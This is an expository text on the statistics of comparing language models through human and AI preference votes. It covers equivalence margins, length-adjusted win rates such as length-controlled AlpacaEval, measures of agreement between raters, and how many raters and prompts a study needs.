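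Two systems can be both significantly different and equivalent if the interval for their difference excludes zero but stays inside the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) came close to this result when it compared ratings of a small trained model with ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a 5-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, inside the chosen margin of 0.25, so the systems passed the equivalence test. The slightly wider 95% interval would just include zero, so the difference was not significant by the usual standard. In a somewhat larger study with the same average difference, the difference would have been significant and the systems would still have passed the equivalence test.

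An equivalence test means little if its margin is chosen after seeing the results, because the margin can then be made wide enough for almost any model to pass. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a model compressed to reduce running costs was as good as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed. When applied to a win rate, assuming the models are equal and the researchers want an 80% chance of passing, the formula gives about 620 independent votes for a margin of 5 points and about 3,900 for a margin of 2.

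A sensible margin for AI labels depends on how much money they save. Lee and colleagues estimated that a summary label cost about 6 cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a person. For that saving, a team might reasonably accept an RLAIF win rate as low as 46% against RLHF. The team only has to rule out win rates below 46%, because it doesn't mind if RLAIF turns out better than RLHF.

A true win rate of 50% would not make two models interchangeable, because one could be better on half the prompts and worse on the other half. Singh found a similar effect with compressed models. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, the two models got different questions right. When Lee and colleagues read summaries themselves, they thought RLAIF invented details less often than RLHF but was sometimes less coherent and grammatical. A newspaper that cares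 most about accuracy and a company that wants polished text could therefore choose differently between these models, even if the win rate were 50%.

### Removing the effect of length

The summaries that raters saw averaged 164 characters for RLAIF, 161 for RLHF and 132 for the baseline. Both trained models' summaries were over 20% longer than the baseline's, which may partly explain why raters preferred them.

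To estimate how much length mattered, Lee and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. For each pair of summaries, they divided the length of the RLAIF summary by the length of the baseline's and recorded whether the rater preferred RLAIF. They then fitted two numbers, a and b, in

P(RLAIF preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × length ratio))

If raters tend to choose longer summaries, b is positive and the curve rises with the ratio. The length-adjusted win rate is the height of the curve at a ratio of 1, where both summaries are equally long. The researchers' adjustment lowered the win rate from 71% to 59%. As a rough estimate, if every RLAIF summary had been 24% longer than its rival, b would need to be about 2.2 to produce that drop. With that slope, making one of two evenly matched summaries 10% longer would raise its chance of winning from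 50% to about 55%.

| Comparison | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | |
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Same-size RLAIF against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF against baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |
| **Helpful dialogue** | | |
| RLAIF against baseline | 63% | 61% |
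| RLHF against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |

On summaries, the length adjustment more than halves each method's lead over 50%, from 21 points to 9 for RLAIF and from 23 to 11 for RLHF. On dialogue, RLAIF's lead falls only from 13 points to 11. Training seems to have helped much more with summaries than with dialogue before the adjustment, but the gains are about the same after it.

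By contrast, the estimated harmless rate at the baseline's average length rises from 88% to 91% for RLAIF and from 76% to 78% for RLHF. On another dataset, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful gain over the baseline after adjusting for length, so the three tasks in the main results are a slightly favourable selection.

### What the adjustment assumes

Lee and colleagues call their method imperfect because it works only if the regression captures the true relationship between length and preference. One reason to doubt that it does is that a length ratio treats the two models differently. Suppose two identical models, A and B, write answers of varying length. A's answer is twice as long as B's in half the pairs and half as long in the rest, and raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time. Each model wins 50% of the votes, and a good adjustment should keep it at 50%. But the fitted curve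 passes through 30% at a ratio of 0.5 and 70% at a ratio of 2, which gives A a win rate of 43% at a ratio of 1. If the researchers swapped the names, B would get 43% instead.

The error arises because a length ratio of 1, meaning equal length, is closer to 0.5 than to 2. Using the logarithm of the ratio would put equal length exactly midway between them and return 50%. A similar error may help explain why RLAIF's win rate against RLHF dropped from 50% to 47% after adjustment, even though its summaries were only three characters longer on average. If so, the other adjusted figures for summaries may also be a little too low.

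The adjusted figures also seem less stable than the raw ones. In the experiment that combined human and AI labels, an RLHF summariser beat the baseline 74% of the time, or 67% after adjustment. In the main experiment the figures were 73% and 61%, so a one-point difference in the raw win rate became six points after adjustment. An adjusted win rate needs its own interval, because the slope of the curve is also an estimate. One way to get it is to draw many random samples from the votes, refit the regression to each and measure how much the adjusted win rate varies. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used this method for its own length-controlled measure.

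A more basic problem is that nobody assigned the lengths at random. A trained model may write more when a post is complicated, and it may also be most useful on those posts. The regression would then attribute to length an advantage that came from handling complicated posts well. More votes would make the curve more precise but would not separate these two effects.

Whether to adjust for length depends on what the extra words add. In the post about the used computer, the RLAIF summary was longer partly because it mentioned that some of the money came from a shared family card. That detail is relevant to the dispute, and the labelling instructions listed coverage of important information as part of a good summary, so an adjustment that discounts it discounts a real improvement. The discount would be fair if the extra words had only repeated that the mother was angry.

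*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into the amount of information it contains, which depends on length, and its desirability, such as how trustworthy it is, which does not. An adjustment for length alone does not distinguish a longer answer with more information from one with more padding. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which used a model to judge written-out reasoning, longer reasoning won when the additional steps were useful and lost when they were just wordy.

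Whether to adjust for length also depends on the task. A summary is supposed to be short, so it is reasonable to compare how well the models use the same space. For a recipe, a user may want an extra paragraph on how to tell when the fish is done, so the raw win rate is closer to what the company wants to know. The adjusted win rate measures only whether training improved the answers in some way besides making them longer.

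Making the models write answers of similar length would rely less on statistical assumptions. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective to encourage this. Raters would then compare summaries of about the same length, so researchers would not need to guess from a curve what the raters would have done. However, the test would no longer cover the models as people would normally use them.

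### Later work on length control

Most later work on length has concerned LLM judges. The best-known method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's. The judge favoured long answers so strongly that developers could raise a model's score just by making it wordier. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

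Their regression adds three terms, which represent the difference between the models, the difference in length, and how difficult the prompt is for the baseline. They calculate the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the prompts. They use the difference in length instead of the ratio and flatten its effect at the extremes, because they think going from 1,000 extra words to 1,100 should matter less than going from none to 100. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every term, so the two adjusted win rates always add to 100%, and a model compared with itself always gets 50%, which avoids the fault in the example of the two identical models.

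After the adjustment, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. The concise answers still lost, perhaps because the adjustment was incomplete or because they left out content that deserved credit. The method can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting how much the length term could explain reduced this to 12.2%.

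The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. One averages the model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on prompts where it wrote less. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Both also reduced the advantage of wordy answers, but by less. Other papers have since used the regression. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, used it to evaluate a model trained by reinforcement learning.

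The main evidence for the adjustment is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. The human votes were not adjusted for length, so they include any preference voters had for long answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the judge had overvalued length compared with people, and that the regression corrected part of the excess.

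That justification doesn't carry over to Lee and colleagues' study, where the votes came from people. Adjusting an LLM judge's verdicts for length can bring them closer to what people choose, but human votes already record those choices, so adjusting them moves the result away from what people chose. The 71% comes from the raters' actual choices, while the 59% is a prediction of how they would have chosen between summaries of equal length. There is no larger set of human votes to check that prediction against, so only a new comparison using summaries of equal length could test it.

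## Agreement between raters

Very different groups of raters can produce the same win rate. In the kitchen example, model A would win about two thirds of the votes if every rater preferred it on two thirds of the questions, or if twenty of the thirty raters always preferred it and the other ten always preferred model B. The company collected only one vote per question, so it doesn't know whether two people reading the same two answers would make the same choice. To find out, researchers give the same pairs of answers to several raters.

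The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two raters choose the same answer from a pair. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected votes on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair, and they could not call a tie. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Random choices would have produced rates of 50% and 25%.

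Kappa rescales the agreement rate so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lv and colleagues randomised which report appeared as "Report 1", so neither label should win more often, and chance agreement is about 50%. With observed agreement of 0.714, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.428, which means the experts achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over chance.

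This idea has several versions for different study designs. Cohen's kappa compares two particular raters who judged the same items, and calculates chance agreement from how often each used each label. Fleiss' kappa pools the labels of all raters, and suits a study like Lv and colleagues', where every item gets the same number of votes but from varying members of a larger group. Their 0.428 is a Fleiss' kappa, and the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts was almost the same, at 0.412.

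Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing votes and unequal numbers of raters, and on a rating scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa also counts large disagreements more heavily, but it compares only two raters at a time.

Kendall's W measures agreement among raters who rank several answers. It does not correct for chance, and three raters who rank at random get a W of about 0.33 on average. Lee and colleagues reported a W of 0.6 to 0.7 for three raters, which means that the correlation between two raters' rankings was only about 0.4 to 0.55 on average.

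An ordinary correlation between raters' scores is a poor substitute for these measures. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes three annotators whose scores correlated at 0.17 to 0.18, which the researchers at first reported as low but positive agreement. But one annotator's average score was 2.86 and another's was 4.35, a difference that correlation ignores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

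### Agreement by subject and task

Agreement among Lv and colleagues' experts varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. With chance agreement at 50%, this means the experts agreed about 75% of the time on law and 67% on the arts. The researchers' explanation is that a reader can verify more of a report about law, while a judgement about art depends more on taste.

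Two older OpenAI studies found similar rates. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, and that hired labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The paper on InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022), an early model trained to follow instructions, reports 73% agreement among the labellers who had supplied training data and 77% among a separate group who had not.

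Other studies have found much less agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed two public datasets of answers to requests, mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found almost no agreement when annotators compared the output of models that reason before answering with that of models that do not.

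| What raters judged | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 73–77% | not given |
| Answers to instructions, 2022 | 73–77% | not given |
| Research reports, all subjects | 71.4% | 0.428 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| User requests, HelpSteer2 | not given | 0.389 (weighted kappa) |
| User requests, MultiPref | not given | 0.268 (weighted kappa) |
| Psychological depth | just over 50% | 0.070 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

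Agreement depends on how different the answers are as well as on the raters' skill, so these figures are not a ranking of skill. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each query, so their experts rarely saw an easy pair. The experts would presumably have agreed more often if each pair had contained one good report and one bad one.

A model can match people's choices more often than people match each other's. Suppose that for every pair, 83% of experts would choose the same report. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), but a model that always picked the more popular report would match any one expert 83% of the time. Researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate between people as the upper limit on how well a model can predict human choices, which sets the limit too low. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate this way when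 they assess a system that identified the preferred report 65.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues' AI labeller agreed with people 78% of the time, slightly above the usual human rates, but for the same reason this does not show that the labeller was as good as a human rater.

### When nearly all labels are alike

Kappa can mislead when raters give almost every item the same label. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences at the right times. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. An annotator who accepts every pair would agree with the other on 99.5% of them whatever the pairs contained, so chance agreement is also 99.5% and the numerator of kappa is zero.

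The same annotators also checked whether 400 requests sounded natural and could be answered. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six different ones. They agreed 97.75% of the time, just below the 97.77% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.010. On another question, both annotators accepted all 400 items, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

When the annotators judged whether a preference applied in each situation, however, they agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. Each label fit about half the situations, so chance agreement was only about 50%. On the matching question, there was only one rejection in 200, which gave the annotators almost no opportunity to show whether they would spot the same faulty pairs, so the kappa of 0 is not evidence of careless work.

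The problem can also affect preference votes, depending on how researchers record them. Suppose two raters each prefer model A on 90% of prompts and agree with each other on 85%. If the researchers record each vote as left or right, with the order randomised, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If they record the same votes as A or B, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. Kappa is high in the first case because the raters choose the same text far more often than they would by guessing, and low in the second because they hardly agree on which prompts B did better on. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could be misled.

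### Why raters disagree

Carelessness is the most obvious cause of disagreement. A rater in a hurry may read only two sentences before choosing. But careful raters also disagree when the answers are nearly equal, such as when two replies give the same cooking time in slightly different words. An ambiguous prompt can also cause disagreement, because "a quick curry" could mean one that cooks fast or one that needs little preparation. Raters may also understand the prompt and both answers but want different things, like the baking enthusiasts and the hurried parent in the kitchen example.

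Researchers need to know why raters disagree because the remedies differ. Discarding votes makes sense if the raters were careless, but if they have different values, it excludes some of the preferences the study was meant to measure.

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in pairs where annotators had chosen opposite answers. They left out pairs where everyone's preference was slight, and still found such conflicts in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then assigned causes to a sample of these pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it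 displayed a command prompt and waited, both reasonable readings of the request.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from rater error. Their evidence about rater error is weak. All ten of their categories describe the prompts or the answers, and none covers inattentive raters. Two AI answers nearly always differ in length or format, so researchers can usually find such a difference whether or not it caused the disagreement. They also left out slight preferences, which removed many of the nearly equal answers. The study gives good evidence that raters often have reasonable grounds to disagree, but it does not measure how often they were careless.

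Written explanations from raters make carelessness easier to detect. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), three raters scored how culturally appropriate AI answers were for Arabic speakers, and the researchers reviewed the 50 answers whose scores differed most. A score contradicted the rater's own explanation in only a few cases. One was an answer about the right age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend, scored 1, 1 and 5.

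### Telling the causes apart

Catch trials are pairs with a known answer, hidden among the real ones. In Lv and colleagues' study, catch trials made up 5% of every batch, and the researchers paused and retrained any expert whose accuracy on them fell below 80%. They also flagged any judgement made in under 3 minutes, since they expected a pair to take 10 to 15 minutes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The researchers excluded 151 of the 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other unusual behaviour.

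A catch trial works well only if its answer is obvious. Lv and colleagues agreed on the answers to theirs "after extensive discussion", which suggests that some were not obvious. An expert who failed a catch trial might have been careless or might have disagreed with the researchers.

Researchers can measure how much of the disagreement comes from unstable choices by showing a rater the same pair again. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study returned after three days and judged 75 pairs a second time, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases: 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The two groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be chance, but its direction is consistent with close pairs causing unstable choices. If raters agree with themselves only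 68% of the time, there is no reason to expect two different raters to agree more often.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what repeated votes can reveal. Suppose the votes on a pair of answers, A and B, split evenly. Half the raters may always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, everyone may waver between the two, or everyone may see no difference and pick one only because the form requires it. With only one vote per person, these three cases look the same.

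Repeating the question identifies the camps, because their members agree with themselves every time but with a random other person only half the time. The general rule is

self-agreement − agreement with others = ½ × variance of the raters' lasting preferences

where a rater's lasting preference is their probability of choosing A minus their probability of choosing B. If raters agree with themselves 80% of the time and with one another 70% of the time, the 10-point gap reflects lasting differences between people. The other 20 points of disagreement would occur even if the same person voted twice. Saravanan and colleagues proved the rule mathematically and tested it only on simulated votes. It assumes that a rater's two votes are independent, so raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

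Raters need an option to call a tie or abstain, because repeated votes alone cannot distinguish raters who waver from raters who see no difference.

Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF and RLHF summaries each won half the time. Raters may have found the two almost equally good, or one group may have consistently preferred RLAIF and another RLHF. The reported Kendall's W does not show which, because it measures agreement on whole rankings, and raters could have reached 0.6 or 0.7 mainly by agreeing that the supervised baseline was worse.

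Raters with the same values can still disagree consistently if they interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give the same answer when asked again. Researchers can find such differences by asking raters for their reasons, or by clarifying the question and checking whether the disagreement disappears.

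Calculating a separate win rate for each rater is another useful check. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, one annotator preferred the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them only 36.7% of the time overall. The researchers interpret this as coherent but opposite tastes, which the average conceals. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, by contrast, the differences between raters could easily have arisen by chance even if they had the same taste. Three annotators compared the same 150 pairs. Two preferred the same model, by 77 votes to 58 and 82 to 51, while the third split 68 to 70.

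Researchers can exclude unreliable raters or give their votes less weight. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeated the same 20 scenarios for every participant and gave more weight to the participants whose answers changed least. This method keeps consistent participants in the data even if their preferences are unusual.

Either method can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a study that excludes raters should still report its win rate with and without them.

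The inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks. In another dataset, one person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think people asked to judge such a reply often have no real preference and give a number because the task requires one.

### What agreement implies for a win rate

A win rate can be informative even when agreement between raters is low. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer model A. Two raters will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and kappa will be 0.04, so one person's vote is a poor guide to another's. But 1,000 independent votes would put the win rate between about 57% and 63%, clearly above 50%.

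Low agreement limits how large the win rate can be. When raters must choose, a win rate of w implies an expected agreement rate of at least w² + (1 − w)², because a model that wins most of the votes must often be picked by raters together. A 71% win rate therefore requires agreement of about 59% or more. If a study reported that win rate with 52% agreement on the same votes, and had enough votes to rule out chance, its data or calculations would be wrong.

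In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how far disagreement over individual answers affects win rates. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair in the MultiPref dataset. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs. Yet replacing the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' changed the six models' win rates by no more than 2.8 percentage points, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. A shift of that size could reverse a 51% win rate but not a 71% one.

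When raters favour different models, collecting more scores from the same raters does not average out their disagreement. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators scored eight systems on 290 items. When the researchers treated all disagreement as random noise, the differences between the systems were highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But the annotators favoured different systems, and when the researchers compared the gaps between systems with how much those gaps varied between annotators, the p-value was 0.76. Another three annotators might well have ranked a different system first.

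A win rate can be invalid even when raters agree closely. Raters told to choose the answer with more words would agree almost perfectly, but their votes would not measure quality. More sensible instructions can also produce agreement by deciding in advance what counts. Lv and colleagues told their experts that when a report's merits conflicted, answering the question came first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Before starting, each expert also had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Both steps probably reduced careless voting, but they also brought the experts closer to the researchers' view of a good report, which readers without that training may not share.

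Raters can also agree because they share a bad habit. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers they compared and found that they tended to skip the later part, especially in the answer they rejected. Those who read less did not disagree more, so the skipping would not have shown up as low agreement. In the kitchen example, model A's reply about leftover rice gives its dangerous advice at the end. If every rater stopped before that point, they could all vote for A, and the agreement rate would be 100%.

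## How many raters and how many prompts

Suppose the kitchen company can afford 3,000 votes for its next test. It could show 3,000 prompts to one rater each or 300 prompts to ten raters each, and it could recruit ten raters or a thousand. The simple margin of error depends only on the number of votes, so it is the same for all these plans, but the real margin can easily be four times larger for one plan than for another.

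The plans differ in the number of prompts (N), votes per prompt (K) and distinct raters. The original kitchen test used 200 prompts, one vote per prompt and 30 distinct raters.

### Several votes on one prompt

Win rates vary between studies partly because each study uses different prompts. Most people might prefer model A's answer about roasting a chicken but model B's answer about sharpening a knife. Win rates also vary because only a few people compare the answers to each prompt. Even if 90% of people would prefer A's chicken answer, a single rater may be among the other 10%.

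Let q be the share of all possible raters who would prefer A on a given prompt. ("Prompt" here includes the two answers on the screen, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.) The between-prompt variance is the variance of q from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance is the average of q(1 − q), which is largest when raters split evenly. Then

variance of the win rate = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / N

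Averaging K votes on each prompt divides the within-prompt variance by K. Averaging over N prompts then divides the sum of this and the between-prompt variance by N. The standard error is the square root of the result.

The agreement rate gives both variances. Two raters disagree on a prompt with probability 2q(1 − q), so the within-prompt variance is half the disagreement rate. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives 0.286/2 = 0.143. A single vote has a total variance of 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%, and that leaves 0.107 between prompts. With these values, 3,000 votes give the following results:

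| Votes per prompt | Prompts | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.9 points | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | about 1,600 |
| 10 | 300 | 2.0 points | about 620 |

One vote per prompt is the most precise plan here and at any other agreement rate. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by K shows why. The bottom becomes the total number of votes, which is fixed, and the top becomes K × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance, which can only grow with K.

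For a fixed number of votes, collecting more votes per prompt reduces precision more when the between-prompt share of the total variance is larger. Here that share is 43%, the same as the experts' kappa, because both figures measure how much votes on the same prompt tend to agree. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) reports corresponding shares of 10% to 53% for three sets of machine translation scores. With the same total number of votes, collecting three per item instead of one would raise the variance of the estimate by a fifth at 10% and double it at 53%.

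The calculation assumes that prompts are free. If someone has to write and check each one, the best number of votes per prompt, K, is the square root of (cost of a prompt / cost of a vote) × (within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance). With the experts' figures, three votes per prompt is best when a new prompt costs about seven times as much as a vote. Prompts rarely cost that much for a team that can draw them from a large existing collection.

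Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested the same choice on real ratings. For each of 181 documents, three professional translators had marked the errors made by up to 15 translation systems. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study matched the direction of every significant difference in the first. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The researchers caution that this may not apply to untrained raters. By the formula, noisier votes would reduce the advantage of more documents but not reverse it.

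Collecting many votes on a few prompts makes it easy to overstate precision. If 300 people all judge the same ten prompts, there are 3,000 votes, and the formula that treats them as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The true figure is about 10 points, almost all of it because ten prompts are a tiny sample of what people ask.

*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark, criticised this mistake. Researchers who compared how people respond to different kinds of words tested whether their results were likely to hold for new people, but not for new words. Clark argued that a claim about language in general has to allow for variation among words as well as among people. Likewise, a claim about a model has to allow for variation among prompts, unless the ten prompts in the test are the only ones that matter.

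### Several votes from one rater

So far the calculation has treated every vote as coming from a new person, but in most studies each rater casts dozens or hundreds. Some raters lean towards one model on nearly every prompt, perhaps because they like detail or dislike a chatty tone. This adds another term to the variance of the win rate:

rater variance / number of distinct raters

The rater variance measures how much raters' win rates for A would differ if each rater judged a very large number of prompts. Adding prompts or collecting more votes from the same raters does not shrink this term.

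Suppose the personal win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of raters fall between 40% and 60%. If the raters share the 3,000 votes equally, the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Distinct raters | 1 vote per prompt | 3 votes per prompt | 10 votes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
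| 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

With ten raters, the number of votes per prompt has little effect on the error, because most of it comes from the raters' individual preferences. A company with ten raters would gain far more from recruiting another ninety than from writing new prompts.

The problem is worst when each rater always makes the same choice. If twenty of the thirty kitchen raters always preferred A and the other ten always preferred B, the 200 votes would reflect only thirty opinions. The 95% interval for A's share of the preferences would run from about 50% to 84%, and another 2,000 votes from the same people would not narrow it.

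Unequal workloads make the panel effectively smaller. If one of thirty raters casts half the votes and the others share the rest equally, the rater term is as large as it would be with about four raters. This can happen unplanned, because some online platforms let fast workers take as many tasks as they like. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, although their evidence was mixed. Results were more stable with equal shares for translations into German, but with very unequal shares for translations into Chinese.

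Pairwise comparison cancels out differences in how harsh raters are, because the same rater judges both answers, but it doesn't cancel out a rater's lasting preference for one model's style. Harshness cancelled out in the same way in Riley and colleagues' translation data. Some translators were harsher than others, so having the same translator rate every system's version of a document made rankings much more stable, roughly doubling the stability for German.

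Researchers can account for repeated prompts or raters with clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes for tests of language models. They group the votes, for instance by prompt, and measure how far each vote is above or below the overall win rate. For every two votes in a group, they multiply the two differences and add the product to the variance. At a win rate of 50%, a vote for A is 0.5 above the average and a vote for B is 0.5 below it. If all three raters of a prompt choose A, every product is positive and the prompt contributes three times as much variance as it would under the simple formula. If they split two to one, it contributes a third as much as under that formula. Prompts on which raters agree therefore widen the interval. Votes can also be grouped by rater, but the result is unreliable when there are only a few raters.

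*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* made this correction for Chatbot Arena votes, grouped by prompt, and found that it changed almost nothing, because visitors to the site write their own prompts and hardly any prompt received more than one vote. The result doesn't show that the correction is unnecessary in studies where several people judge the same prompt.

A more worrying calculation in the same paper assumes that every vote in a study is very slightly correlated with every other, perhaps because all the raters came from one agency. If the true win rate is 55%, a study needs about 1,050 independent votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. With a correlation of just 0.001 between all votes, no number of votes is enough. A correlation that small would arise if different agencies' raters gave average win rates that varied by about 1.6 points. A company that used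 one agency could then never get its standard error below about 1.6 points, but it would need a standard error of about 1.5 points to have a 90% chance of detecting the five-point lead.

There is little evidence on how many distinct raters a preference study needs in practice. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages. It took 100 to 200 listeners, depending on how many systems were compared, to get a ranking close to the one from the full data. More listeners presumably also meant more votes, so the figure probably reflects the number of votes as well as the number of listeners. It is still far above the three annotators who judged everything in several of the studies already described.

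### How many votes it takes to detect a difference

Before collecting any votes, researchers should work out a study's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. The usual target is 80%. For independent votes, a standard approximation, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also uses, is

votes needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × (true win rate − 0.5)²)

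The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 200 votes, 55% about 780, and 52% about 4,900. Halving the lead over 50% quadruples the number of votes needed.

The kitchen test, with 200 votes, had about a 99% chance of detecting a true win rate of 65%, but only a 29% chance of detecting one of 55%. Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 200 votes, a result has to be about 57% or higher to be significant in A's favour, so if the true win rate were 55%, every significant win for A would overstate it.

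Models trained on AI feedback are usually compared with a supervised baseline and with an RLHF model, and the second comparison needs far more votes. Lee and colleagues' summarising model beat its supervised baseline 71% of the time, and fewer than 50 independent votes are enough to detect a true win rate that high. On helpful dialogue, their RLAIF model beat the RLHF model 52% of the time, and detecting a true win rate of 52% would take 4,900 independent votes. If each prompt gets three votes and raters agree as often as Lv and colleagues' experts did, the number rises to about 9,100. Lee and colleagues collected only about 6,000 human ratings across all their experiments, too few to detect a two-point difference between AI and human labels.

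These figures exclude ties. If a third of comparisons end in a tie, the company needs about 1,170 comparisons to get 780 votes for one model or the other.

Many published studies have been too small to detect modest differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed experiments from a major 2019 language-processing conference in which people rated text on a scale. Of these, 57% collected three ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. More than a quarter did not report how many raters they used. A pairwise study with 100 prompts and three votes per prompt would have 80% power only if the true win rate were about 61% or more, assuming its raters agreed as often as Lv and colleagues' experts. Spreading the same 300 votes over 300 prompts would lower that threshold to about 58%.

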